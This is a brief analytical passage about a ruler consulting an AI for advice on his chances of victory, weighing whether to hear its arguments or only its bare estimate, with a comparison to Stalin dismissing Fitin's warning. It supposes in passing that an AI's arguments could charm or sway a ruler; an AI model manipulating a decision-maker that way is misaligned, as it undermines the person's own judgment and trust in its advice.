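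The ruler could avoid being charmed by the AI's argument by asking only for its estimate of his chances. But if he is 80 per cent sure of victory, an unexplained estimate of 30 per cent gives him little reason to change his mind, and he can dismiss it as quickly as Stalin dismissed Fitin's warning.
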